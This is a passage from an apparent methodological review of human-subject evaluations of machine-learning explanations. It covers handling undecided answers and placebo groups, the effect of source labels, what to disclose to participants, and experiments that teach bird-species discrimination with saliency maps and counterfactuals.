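A *z* above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level, and the *z* of 2.45 here gives a *p* of about 0.014. Splitting the ties and treating the result as 200 ordinary votes gives 30 / √200 ≈ 2.12. This calculation is wrong because a vote that always splits evenly adds none of the random variation of a real vote. With the correct variance, *z* is 2.45 again. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* also notes that half-wins can work well for estimating strengths but violate the model's binomial assumption.

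Dividing the undecided answers in the same 60:40 ratio as the others would be worse, because it would give 120 to 80 and raise *z* to 2.83, as if 50 people who declined to choose had confirmed the result. Testing software can make such decisions easy to overlook. Compusense's *Question Type*, a help page for one such program, describes a setting that either discards "no preference" answers or splits them evenly.

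If the 50 undecided people in this example had been forced to choose and had guessed, their answers would have added noise, and the expected result would be 115 to 85, with a *z* of 2.12. If they had a hidden leaning towards A, forced choice would give a stronger result than dropping them, but only if more than about 55% of them picked A.

### Comparing the answers with a placebo group

Now suppose that a separate group of 200 people judges a placebo pair under the same conditions. Eighty choose the explanation labelled A, 80 choose the one labelled B and 40 are undecided. A chi-squared test measures how far two sets of counts differ, relative to the differences that chance would produce. With two groups of equal size, each answer category contributes its squared difference divided by its total:

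χ² = (90 − 80)²/170 + (60 − 80)²/140 + (50 − 40)²/90 ≈ 4.56.

With three possible answers there are 2 degrees of freedom, and *p* is about 0.10. The apparent win for A is no longer significant.

The placebo group's counts are also uncertain, and ignoring this would change the conclusion. If the researchers treated 80/80/40 as the exact pattern for identical explanations, χ² would be 8.75 and *p* about 0.013. Food researchers call the expected share of preferences between identical samples an identicality norm. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) used simulations and found that an earlier test against such a norm produced too many false positives unless the norm came from a very large sample. Of the five chi-squared tests they compared, two performed well, with high statistical power, at the sample sizes typical of recent research.

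A large placebo group is therefore valuable. If 2,000 people had judged the placebo pair and answered in the same proportions, χ² would be about 8.0 and *p* about 0.018. The norm must also come from similar people answering the same question. Hasegawa and colleagues warn that the wrong norm makes a wrong conclusion more likely, and an American norm would clearly have been wrong for their Japanese participants.

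The two tests give different results for the example because they measure different things. The *z* test compares A with B among people who chose. If the survey randomises the sides, false preferences should fall equally on both explanations, so the test remains valid without a placebo group. The chi-squared test compares the whole pattern of answers, including how many people were undecided, and it can detect a division of opinion that the *z* test misses. If 95 people chose A, 95 chose B and only 10 were undecided, almost everyone would have a preference, but they would be evenly split over which explanation was better. The *z* statistic would be zero, while the comparison with the placebo group would give χ² ≈ 20.6.

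In the original example, 75% of people expressed a preference for the real pair and 80% did so for the placebo pair. The real difference between A and B therefore did not make people more willing to choose. A cautious report would say that A led among those who chose, and that the overall pattern was not clearly different from that of a placebo pair.

### Davidson's model for ties

With more than two explanations, researchers can include undecided answers in the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every explanation a strength *s*. Bush, Burgess and Street (2010), in *Optimal Designs for Stated Choice Experiments that Incorporate Ties*, set out an extension that Davidson published in 1970. It gives the undecided answer a weight of its own, *v*√(*s_A s_B*). The three probabilities are

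P(A) = s_A / D,

P(B) = s_B / D,

P(undecided) = v√(s_A s_B) / D,

where D = s_A + s_B + v√(s_A s_B).

The parameter *v* describes how readily people give undecided answers. If *v* is zero, the formulas reduce to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. To fit the example, set *s_B* to 1:

- The ratio of wins gives s_A = 90/60 = 1.5.
- The undecided answers give v = 50/√(90 × 60) ≈ 0.68.
- The undecided weight is therefore 0.68 × √1.5 ≈ 0.83, and D ≈ 3.33.
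- The model returns 1.5/3.33 = 45% for A, 30% for B and 25% undecided.

The model matches the data perfectly because it has two free parameters and the data contain only two independent shares, so the match is not evidence for the model. The model can be tested by fitting the same *v* to many pairs of explanations. It implies that undecided answers are most common when the two explanations are equally strong. With *v* at 0.68, 25% of answers would be undecided for an equal pair, and 17% if one explanation were nine times as strong as the other.

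Davidson's formula preserves the odds between A and B. Among people who choose, A beats B with odds of 1.5 to 1, which is the ratio of their strengths. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares Davidson's formula with an alternative by Rao and Kupper, which assumes that judges miss small differences and choose an explanation only when it beats the other by more than a threshold. Fitted to the same example, the Rao-Kupper model gives a strength ratio of about 1.38, even though the odds among people who choose are still 1.5 to 1. Researchers who publish strengths therefore need to name the model they used.

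Food researchers often use a threshold model too. *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol* (Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff) describes one with a parameter for the difference between the products and another for how large a difference a person needs before choosing. In *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015) fit such a model to real and placebo pairs together, so the placebo answers help separate response bias from preference.

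Adding an undecided option does not require a new choice of pairs. Bush and colleagues prove that the best designs for the Bradley-Terry model are also best for Davidson's if the items compared are about equally strong. Undecided answers do make the survey less informative about the strengths. If the items are about equally strong and the model also holds for forced choices, each answer carries 2/(2 + *v*) as much information as a forced choice. For a *v* of 0.68 this is 75%, so 200 answers would be worth about 149 forced choices.

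*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* found that Davidson's model fitted significantly worse than the simpler methods of dropping, splitting or doubling the ties. The ties there came from differences in algorithm performance too small to matter, so the result may not hold for human answers. A single *v* also lumps together people who are undecided for different reasons. For health surveys in which people can decline every option, Campbell and Erdem (2018) conclude that no single method of analysis is best and recommend comparing several models.

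### Undecided answers in two published surveys

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) offered an undecided option in a survey of saliency maps. Thirty students, most of them new to machine learning, compared pairs of maps and could answer "Similar for both Images". The researchers tested whether people favour maps that point towards realistic changes to an image over maps that look more like random noise. They did not tell the students that the images were explanations.

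In one task, the researchers used small photographs and asked the students which map better highlighted the object. In two tasks, they used handwritten digits and asked which map was more structured. In the first digit task, the researchers had split each map into a realistic part and a noise-like part, and the students compared the parts. In the second, they compared two ordinary maps of the same digit.

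van Onzenoodt, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Blue Noise Plots*, studied charts and not explanations, but their survey had the same three-way form. A jitter plot shows one variable as dots and moves them up or down at random to reduce overlap. A Blue Noise Plot spaces the dots more evenly. Twelve people saw both charts for nine data sets and said which, if either, they preferred.

| Comparison | Chose the favoured image | Chose the other | Undecided | Favoured share without ties |
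|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 217 (72.3%) | 36 (12.0%) | 47 (15.7%) | 86% |
| Digits, two parts of a map | 580 (96.7%) | 0 | 20 (3.3%) | 100% |
| Digits, two ordinary maps | 315 (52.5%) | 143 (23.8%) | 142 (23.7%) | 69% |
| Blue Noise Plots and jitter plots | 67 (62.0%) | 10 (9.3%) | 31 (28.7%) | 87% |

Bordt and colleagues report how often students chose each image but not how often they chose neither. The undecided counts in the table are the remainder, so they would include any questions that students skipped. The counts for the charts are calculated from the published percentages of 108 answers.

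In the saliency-map survey, undecided answers were rarest where the maps differed most by the researchers' measure, and most common where they differed least. Davidson's model would predict this, although the tasks also differed in their images and questions. The treatment of ties makes a large difference for the two ordinary digit maps, where the favoured map has 69% of the decided answers but barely more than half of all answers. The survey's wording also makes ties ambiguous, because a student who found both maps equally meaningless would have had to answer "similar" too.

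In the chart survey, participants also rated which chart was more visually appealing, on a four-point scale with no neutral answer. These ratings sometimes differed from their answers to the preference question, which let them report no preference. For a data set called "tooth", the ratings significantly favoured the Blue Noise Plot, but 58% of participants reported no preference. For "diamond", 83% preferred the Blue Noise Plot, but the difference in ratings was small and not significant. Twelve participants are too few to establish why the answers differed, and asking which chart is more appealing is not the same as asking which one people prefer. Still, either question alone would have given a different impression of which data sets suit the new chart.

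The researchers also tested Blue Noise Plots by asking people to pick the curve that matched a dot plot. With 160 usable participants, they measured how different two curves had to be before people could usually tell which was right. The median difference needed was 0.34 with Blue Noise Plots and 0.38 with jitter plots (*p* = 0.044). This result also favors Blue Noise Plots, but it is much less striking than the preference result, where 87% of decided answers favored them.

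### What a report needs to state

Readers need the exact question and the wording of every answer option, since different people would choose "similar", "no preference" and "cannot tell". They also need the three counts for each pair. A reader can work out every share in the example from 90, 60 and 50, whereas 60% alone doesn't show that a quarter of participants didn't choose.

The report should name the method for handling ties and state whether the researchers chose it before they saw the data. If another reasonable method would change the conclusion, the report should give that result too. For a placebo comparison, it should also explain how the researchers made the placebo pair, who the judges were, how many there were, and their three counts. It should also give the number of participants beside the number of answers, such as twelve people and 108 answers for the chart survey.

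## Deciding what participants are told

Researchers might call the husky survey "blind" because participants don't know which method produced each saliency map. They might also mean that participants don't know that the classifier answered "wolf", that the animal was really a husky, or that the highlighting represents what the classifier relied on. Researchers can withhold some of these facts and disclose others, and each choice has its own risks.

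| What participants do not know | Bias that telling them can cause | Understanding that secrecy can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Which method or author made the explanation | They judge the name's reputation | They cannot consider the method's known strengths and faults |
| What the model predicted | They copy the prediction or read it into the explanation | They cannot tell which output the explanation is about |
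| What the correct answer is | They mark down an accurate explanation because the model was wrong | They may not notice that the model was wrong |
| What the explanation is for | They look for what the researchers seem to expect | They misread the colours or judge the map as a picture |

### Names and source labels

Most of the evidence on names comes from studies of ordinary text. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers compare human and AI texts in three tasks: rephrased encyclopedia paragraphs, news summaries and persuasive arguments. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct labels ("Human Generated" and "AI Generated"), and some saw the labels swapped. Each combination of task and labelling had 600 pairs, and three workers judged each pair.

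The paper scores a text by its average number of votes out of three, so the AI paragraphs' blind score of 1.537 means they got 51.2% of votes. The table converts all the results to the AI text's vote share.

| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

Workers who were not told who wrote the texts slightly favoured the AI ones. When the texts were labelled, the one marked as human received 61–77% of the votes, whoever had written it. The abstract reports a preference of over 30% for human labels, but that is a relative increase. Correct labels raised the human paragraphs' share of the votes from 48.8% to 64.8%, a gain of 16 percentage points.

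Swapping the labels helps separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. Averaging the AI paragraphs' shares with correct and swapped labels gives 51.8%, very close to their blind share. Workers also had to choose between texts they found hard to tell apart, so many may have used the label to break a tie. A label might matter less if one text were clearly better.

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found a much weaker effect when participants rated relationship advice one text at a time. People had written half of the texts and GPT-4 the other half. In the first experiment, with 641 participants in the analysis, the label (human, AI or none) made no significant difference. In the second, with 500 participants, every page repeated the label beside an icon. Advice labelled as human scored 3.91 out of 5 for quality, compared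 with 3.60 for advice labelled as AI, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.26). The true author made about twice as much difference (*d* = 0.53), with GPT-4's advice scoring higher.

The first experiment may have missed an effect because many people overlooked the label. The researchers excluded the about 31% of people who failed a question about their instructions, leaving 268 with the AI label, 218 with the human label and 155 with none. If random assignment made the groups about equal, these exclusions removed half of the unlabelled group and about 14% of the AI-label group. The remaining groups may therefore no longer have been comparable.

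A label can also make people less critical. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people news comments under one of five labelling conditions and asked them to rate how logical each comment was from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. Flawed ones averaged 3.35 when labelled as human-written, 2.53 when labelled as AI-written, and 2.40 with no label. This interaction between label and fallacy was large (partial η² = 0.44, which compares the size of an effect with the unexplained variation). Since flawed comments scored about as low with no label as with the AI label, the human label seems to have made readers more lenient.

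Other researchers have revealed the source partway through. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), 261 people in Japan rated a text's author, were told that AI had written or edited some share of the text, from 0% to 100%, and then rated the author again. Across 990 evaluations, ratings fell further as the stated share rose. The effect on trustworthiness was almost twice the effect on competence (coefficients of −3.24 and −1.77, each on a score summed over six questions). Asking the same questions twice makes the purpose fairly obvious, so some people may have changed their ratings because the researchers seemed to expect it.

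Participants can also think less of an author without thinking less of the text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of persuasion studies, describes an experiment in which revealing that an AI wrote the advice made participants rate the source as less competent but did not lower their ratings of the advice's quality.

Telling readers that AI edited a text can even make them more likely to prefer it. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave 69 readers with a technical background three abstracts for the same paper: the original, a version edited by a language model, and one the model had written from the full paper. Readers who were told which was which chose the edited version 55% of the time. The others showed no significant preference and guessed the source no better than chance.

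Blind readers often commented on signs of authorship, such as odd phrasing, while informed readers wrote more about evidence and clarity. So blinding doesn't guarantee that people will focus on the content. But the blind readers had to guess the source before they chose, which probably encouraged them to look for clues. It would be better to ask for that guess at the end of the survey.

No published experiment appears to have varied whether people know which method produced an explanation of a model. We can only infer from these text studies that method names would bias a survey of explanations, and the size of the bias would probably depend on the participants. "SHAP" means nothing to most crowd workers, but a machine-learning researcher may have a firm opinion of it. Almost anyone might react to learning that a person wrote one list of concepts and GPT-4 wrote the other.

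Participants may recognise the source of an explanation even when its name is removed. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared AI systems' answers to medical questions without identifying the systems. The researchers made the version with citations a secondary comparison, because the choice and style of citations could reveal which system had answered. Explanation methods can also be recognisable, for example by their colour scheme.

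*Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) presented its heatmaps in random order, labelled A, B and C. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) showed raters sets of images that represent features inside a model, without the method's name or a text label. The raters had to describe what the images had in common, and a text label could have suggested the answer.

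### The model's output and the correct answer

Participants in a preference survey need to see the model's output, but in a test of performance, showing it can make an explanation seem more useful than it is. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) tested people on detecting deception. Explanations alone helped only slightly. People who saw the model's predicted label were right 61.9% of the time, a relative improvement of 21% over the control group, which implies that the control group was right about 51% of the time. People who saw the label and a heatmap were right 72.5% of the time. That is about 21 points better than the control group, but the label alone accounts for about half of the gain.

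Hiding the model's output is hard because the explanation may reveal it. Colin and colleagues removed the explanations from their test phase partly for this reason. Another solution is to reveal the output in stages. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (2022), people first guessed the model's label from highlighted words. They then saw the model's actual label and confidence, and answered further questions about the explanation. Their initial guesses therefore measure how well they could predict the label before seeing it.

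Withholding the correct answer causes a different problem, because people have to notice the model's mistakes themselves. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) had 225 people judge invented classifiers, three of which were right 73% of the time. These three seemed more accurate when their mistakes fell on items that people also found hard to classify. The study included no explanations, but it suggests that people may approve of an explanation for a wrong output because they don't know the output is wrong.

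*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) reversed the usual arrangement by showing participants the correct answer and hiding the prediction. The 139 participants saw a photograph, its correct label and one explanation, then judged whether the classifier had been right. If they had seen both labels, they could have answered by comparing them. The classifier was right in half the cases, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

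| Explanation | Judgments that were right | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 69.8% | 75.2% | 64.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 60.3% | 78.4% | 42.1% |
| LRP | 58.3% | 74.8% | 41.7% |
| SHAP | 55.8% | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| LIME | 54.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.2% | 56.1% | 50.4% |

The confidence scores showed how strongly the classifier favoured its top three answers, and the other explanations were heatmaps in a shared colour scheme. The scores did best, but they are almost a direct hint, since a classifier that strongly favours one answer is more likely to be right. A person can use them without understanding why the classifier chose its answer.

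The paper concludes that Grad-CAM was among the best methods for helping people trust a decision and that SHAP was the best for helping them question one. Much of this difference comes from people's general tendency to answer "right" with Grad-CAM and "wrong" with SHAP. The figures imply that people called the classifier right in 68% of Grad-CAM cases but only 28% of SHAP cases. Someone who always answered "wrong" would spot every wrong prediction without looking at the explanation.

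### How to read the explanation and what to look for

One participant in this study found it hard to judge without knowing whether the classifier had learned to recognise the class in question. If a classifier has never learned "husky", it cannot give that answer, whatever the heatmap shows. Labarta and colleagues warn that a list of the trained classes could bias people towards answering "yes" for classes on the list and "no" for the rest. That would be a serious problem if only some of the photographs belonged to trained classes, but these photographs came from a test set for ImageNet, the standard collection whose 1,000 classes such classifiers learn. The researchers could therefore have told participants that the classifier had been trained on every class in the study, without favouring either answer for a particular photograph.

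Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, varied what participants knew in a study of model explanations. Some of their dog-breed classifiers were sound, while the flawed ones relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had added to the training photographs. The researchers randomly divided 200 people into two groups and told only one group that there might be such signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

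| What participants saw | Blind, sound | Blind, flawed | Informed, sound | Informed, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, a saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, scores for chosen concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

No explanation led blind participants to clearly reject the flawed classifier, and only TCAV led informed participants to do so. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept the user specifies in advance, so it makes sense that it helps people who know what to look for.

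However, informed participants with TCAV also gave the sound classifier a lower median rating, 3 instead of 4. The gap between the sound and flawed classifiers was one point in both groups, so the warning may have made people more suspicious in general but no better at telling the classifiers apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. The study does show why participants need to see some sound models too, since otherwise researchers couldn't distinguish general suspicion from skill at detecting flaws.

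Instructions on how to read an explanation are less risky. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) showed descriptions of the task, the model and the explanation on the same screen as the input and output. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* gave participants a one-page tutorial that covered heatmaps, then four screening questions. The wording should explain the format without suggesting which explanation is better. For example, "Red areas increased the classifier's score for wolf" only explains the format, but "a good map marks the animal" would lead participants to choose map B in the husky survey.

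### Measuring the effect of disclosure

Researchers who don't know whether a fact will bias participants can test this by telling it to only one of two groups. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023) randomly assigned young adults to read messages about vaping with true source labels (70 people) or without labels (72 people). The same design works for studies of explanations.

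Suppose that researchers show pairs of saliency maps to 400 people, each of whom judges one pair. They randomly assign 200 people to see the methods' names and 200 to see only "Map 1" and "Map 2". Both groups get the same pairs, question and instructions, with the sides randomised. Method A wins 50% of the blind answers and 62% of the informed ones, so the estimated effect of showing the names is 12 percentage points. Its standard error is

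√(0.50 × 0.50/200 + 0.62 × 0.38/200) ≈ 0.049,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 points. The names probably helped A, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

With only 100 people in each group, the same percentages would not show that the names had an effect. The informed group's 62% would differ significantly from an even split (*z* = 2.4) and the blind group's 50% would not, but the interval for the difference between the groups would run from about −2 to 26 points, which includes zero. The results from Akpinar and colleagues need the same caution, because a significant preference in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other do not establish a difference between the groups. A study would need about 265 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12-point effect.

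At the end, the researchers should ask the informed group which names they saw, and the blind group whether they recognised a method. The main analysis should count all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, even those who forgot the names. Excluding participants can make the groups unequal, as may have happened with the relationship advice.

A third group could see the names swapped, as in the study by Zhu and colleagues. This would show whether A's name also helps B's maps, but it requires deceiving participants and telling them the truth afterwards.

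Participants who are told which method made each map can have good reason to let the name influence their choice. People usually can't see for themselves which map is faithful, so choosing A because of its name is reasonable if they know it has done well in faithfulness tests. But their choice then reflects A's reputation and gives little evidence about whether its maps are clear.

### Which facts to reveal

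In most surveys, it is sensible to hide who or what made the explanation, but to tell participants what the task is and how to read the explanation. Method names rarely help a person understand a map, and the text studies suggest that source labels can shift choices considerably. Without instructions, participants may just choose the map that looks nicer.

Whether participants should see the model's output and the correct answer depends on the claim being tested. In a simulation test, unlike in a preference survey, researchers have to hide the model's output until the participant has answered. Participants should see the correct answer if they have to judge whether an explanation reveals a mistake, but otherwise it can distract them from the explanation. In a teaching experiment, researchers may also have to avoid telling learners that some explanations are fake, as with the random highlights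 in the SCOUT study.

The rule about names has an exception. If a hospital will show doctors explanations with a company's name on them, a survey about how doctors will react should include the name. A blind group would still be useful, because it would show how much of the reaction was due to the name.

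## Teaching people to tell two classes apart with visual explanations

Telling two similar bird species apart is a convenient skill for a teaching experiment because most people can't do it at first, many can learn it within minutes, and image classifiers do it much better than untrained people. Three research teams tested explanations on CUB, a public collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and the second and third each changed the design of the one before. A fourth team used generated images to teach people about butterflies and simulated black holes.

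### The procedure

The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers choose two classes that novices confuse.
2. They replace any telling names with neutral labels, such as "Alpha" and "Bravo".
3. Participants take a pre-test, in which they classify images before any teaching.
4. Participants train on labelled images. One group also gets explanations, and a control group does not.
5. Everyone classifies new images without explanations or feedback.

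The two classes should be hard to tell apart but possible to learn. If one bird is red and the other blue, both groups will score close to 100% and the explanations can't make a difference. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) found suitable pairs automatically by matching each species with the one the classifier most often confused it with. People may confuse different species than a classifier does, so it is worth trying the pairs on a few novices first. The paper also hid the species' names because some names, such as "Red Headed Woodpecker", tell participants what to look for.

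With neutral labels, the pre-test doesn't measure whether a participant can already tell the two birds apart. Someone who has never seen either bird can't know which one the researchers call Alpha, so she can only honestly answer "don't know", even if she can see that the photographs show two different species. Researchers could instead show one labelled photograph of each species before the pre-test, or ask whether two photographs show the same species.

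The final test needs new images, since participants might remember the old ones. But if the new images are easier than the pre-test images, scores will rise even if nobody has learned anything. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) avoids this problem by using two sets of images, A and B. Half of the participants judged set A before training and set B afterwards, and the other half did the reverse. If the training is useless and people get 60% of set A and 70% of set B right, the first half will seem to gain 10 percentage points and the second half will seem to lose 10, so the average gain is correctly zero.

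Mac Aodha and colleagues shuffled the order of the answer buttons for each learner, just as a preference survey should shuffle which option appears on which side.

### The learning gain

A participant's learning gain is the change in her accuracy:

gain = accuracy after training − accuracy before training.

The effect of the explanations is the difference between the two groups' average gains:

effect = (after_E − before_E) − (after_C − before_C),

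where *E* is the group with explanations and *C* is the control group. Suppose that people who learn the viceroy and queen butterflies with heatmaps improve from 54% to 81%, and people who see only the labelled photographs improve from 52% to 71%. The gains are 27 and 19 points, so the heatmaps added an estimated 8 points. The other 19 points came from seeing labelled photographs and getting used to the task. A study with no control group would credit the heatmaps with all 27. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student* (2024) measures a gain of this kind by comparing ten images that participants classify before working with an AI's help with ten that they classify afterwards.

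*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) defines the effect as the difference between the two groups' average scores on new cases, with no pre-test. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, differences in prior knowledge should roughly cancel out.

When nobody knows anything at the start, comparing only the scores after teaching can be more precise than first subtracting each person's pre-test score. On ten questions with two possible answers, people who guess will average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Subtracting these pre-test scores adds their random variation to the result without correcting for any real difference in knowledge. A pre-test is more useful when some participants may already know the classes.

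The four studies below depend on comparing final scores. Two had no pre-test, and in the other two every participant answered "Don't know" to every pre-test question.

### Feedback after a mistake

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, taught people with counterfactuals that show which parts of two birds to compare. If a participant sees an Alpha bird and answers "Bravo", a program finds a photograph of a Bravo bird in a similar pose. The classifier represents each photograph as a 7 × 7 grid of cells, and the program tries replacing each of the 49 Alpha cells with each of the 49 Bravo cells. Out of these 2,401 swaps, it picks the one that most increases the classifier's score for Bravo. The participant then sees the matching regions highlighted. For a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, the method highlighted both birds' beaks.

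In each session, participants learned to tell apart one pair of bird species from nine training images. The screen showed an example of each species next to the bird they had to classify, and they got feedback only after a wrong answer. They then classified five test images from memory. The 26 participants were graduate students in machine learning. They completed an average of 6.2 sessions each and took just under four minutes per session.

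| Feedback after a wrong answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 78.77% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap of the regions that mattered most | 74.29% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 71.09% |

People shown the counterfactuals scored 7.7 points higher than people given plain feedback, or about two more correct answers in every five sessions. Goyal and colleagues call this difference significant at a confidence level of 87%, but the usual threshold is 95%. If the explanations had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time. The confidence level for the lead over Grad-CAM was only 51%, so chance would produce a lead at least that large about half the time. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison needs further study.

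If the tests were two-sided, these confidence levels imply 95% intervals of about −2 to 18 points for the advantage of counterfactuals over plain feedback and about −8 to 17 points for their advantage over Grad-CAM. The results are therefore compatible with either a large benefit from counterfactuals or no benefit.

A smaller study in the same paper checked whether the results depended on familiarity with machine learning. Nine people with no knowledge of the subject completed five sessions each. They got 72.4% of the test images right with counterfactuals and 61.7% without explanations. This gap of 10.7 points is larger than the one for the graduate students, but it comes from only 225 test answers. Even if these were evenly split and independent of one another, the 95% interval would run from about −1.5 to 23 points, so the second study adds only weak support to the first.

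The groups in the main study differed only in their feedback, which helps isolate the effect of the explanation. However, the counterfactual feedback also included a photograph of the other species in a similar pose, and the descriptions of the other two kinds of feedback mention no such photograph. Seeing two birds in similar poses could help people notice the differences without any highlighting, so the advantage of the counterfactuals may come partly from the choice of images.

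Participants also received different amounts of teaching, because they got feedback only after mistakes. Someone who got three of the nine training images wrong saw three explanations, while someone who made lucky guesses might have seen none. The difference between the groups would probably have been larger if everyone had seen an explanation for every image.

### Hiding the rest of the bird

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020, *SCOUT*) pointed out another weakness in this design. The whole bird stayed visible during the feedback, so learners could pick up differences that the explanation had not highlighted. They say the earlier results show that counterfactual feedback is much more effective than telling people whether they are right, which is too strong a claim for a difference at 87% confidence. But their criticism is reasonable, and they changed the design to address it.

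Their method finds the regions to highlight without trying thousands of swaps, which makes it fast enough to give feedback during a lesson. For each point in a photograph of species A, it calculates

d = a_A × (max a_B − a_B) × a_S.

Here *a_A* is how strongly that point supports A, *a_B* is how strongly it supports B, *max a_B* is the highest value of *a_B* in the photograph, and *a_S* is how much the point contributes to the classifier's confidence. The product is large only where all three factors are large. A yellow belly that both species have scores low because it supports B as well as A. The method does the same for a photograph of species B with the roles reversed, then highlights the highest-scoring regions of both photographs.

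The experiment used only one pair of species, the hooded warbler and the Kentucky warbler, which people cannot tell apart by colour alone. Learners saw ten pairs of photographs in which everything except the highlighted regions was dark, and were told not to let the dark areas distract them. Before the lesson, all the learners answered "Don't know" to all 20 questions. Afterwards, they answered 20 questions without that option. One control group saw photographs with random regions highlighted and did not know that the regions were random. Another saw the entire photographs.

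| What learners saw in the lesson | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Regions chosen by SCOUT, with the rest dark | 95% |
| Entire photographs | 77% |
| Random regions, with the rest dark | 60% |

According to the abstract, the explanations improved accuracy from chance level (50%) to 95%, a gain of 45 points. But people who saw the entire photographs with no explanation gained 27 points, so the explanations account for at most the remaining 18.

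The explanations look better when compared with the random group, which scored 35 points lower, but this comparison is not neutral. Darkening random parts of a bird often hides the features that distinguish it, which is probably why this group did worse than people who saw the whole image. The comparison still rules out the idea that any bright patch on a dark background helps people concentrate.

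The 18-point advantage over entire photographs may have arisen because SCOUT marked useful regions, because the darkness hid distractions, or both. To separate these effects, another group could see the same regions outlined, with the rest of the bird still visible. A further group could see regions marked by a bird expert, much as field guides point out distinguishing features. Comparing the results with this group's would show whether the classifier's explanations teach as well as ordinary ones.

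The paper doesn't report how many learners took part or how much their scores varied. An 18-point difference would be convincing with 100 people in each group, but not with five. The experiment also used only one pair of species, so the result could depend on how easy those two birds are to tell apart once someone knows where to look.

### Comparing three kinds of counterfactual

Vandenhende and colleagues kept SCOUT's three phases but used 155 pairs of species, so the results depend much less on any one pair. They compared the two earlier methods with their own new one, using 25 crowd workers.

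The new method addresses a fault in the counterfactuals of Goyal and colleagues. The swap that most changes the classifier's score can replace a wing with a head, so the explanation invites the learner to compare two different body parts. Vandenhende and colleagues added a second score for how likely two cells are to show the same part. The program chooses the swap that maximises

log(classifier's probability for the other species) + 0.4 × log(similarity of the parts).

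In a version that used one comparison photograph, as the teaching study did, this increased the share of swaps with a matching body part from 8.3% to 22.0%. The true shares are higher, because the check uses one labelled point per part, and a wing can cover several cells.

Workers first saw ten test images and answered "Don't know" to all of them. They then studied ten pairs of photographs, with one region highlighted in each photograph and the rest blurred. Finally, they answered questions about the same test images, whose answers they had not been shown. The researchers ran the study twice, once with training pairs chosen at random and once with the pairs where their own method had the greatest advantage at matching body parts.

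| Method | Accuracy, random pairs | Accuracy, pairs chosen for the matching advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Vasconcelos (SCOUT) | 77.4% | 62.8% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5% | 82.1% |

On the random pairs, which give the fairer comparison, the new method led SCOUT by 3.1 points and the method of Goyal and colleagues by 3.8. The paper gives no confidence intervals. If each method had one session with ten test questions for every pair of species, the margin of error for the 3.1-point lead would be about ±2.9 points, without allowing for all the answers coming from only 25 people. The new method may well be slightly better, but the evidence is weak.

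The second column shows leads of about 18 and 19 points, but the researchers chose those pairs to exaggerate the difference between the methods, so that they could test whether matching body parts matters for teaching. The results suggest that it does. Most of the change came from the other two methods, whose accuracy was 12.4 and 14.6 points lower than with random pairs, while the new method's accuracy was only 1.6 points higher. The blurring probably made the mismatches more harmful. Someone who sees only the wing of one bird and the head of another can't compare the same part on both, whereas with the whole photographs she could have ignored the highlighting and found a difference herself.

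This study isolates the effect of which regions are highlighted better than the other two bird studies do, because all three methods explained the same classifier and used the same photographs, blurring and number of regions. But it had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the methods teaches better than ordinary photographs. SCOUT's control group scored 77% with entire photographs, about the same as this study's workers did with explanations of random pairs. The comparison shows why the missing group matters, but it doesn't show that the explanations were useless, because the two studies used different birds, people and lessons.

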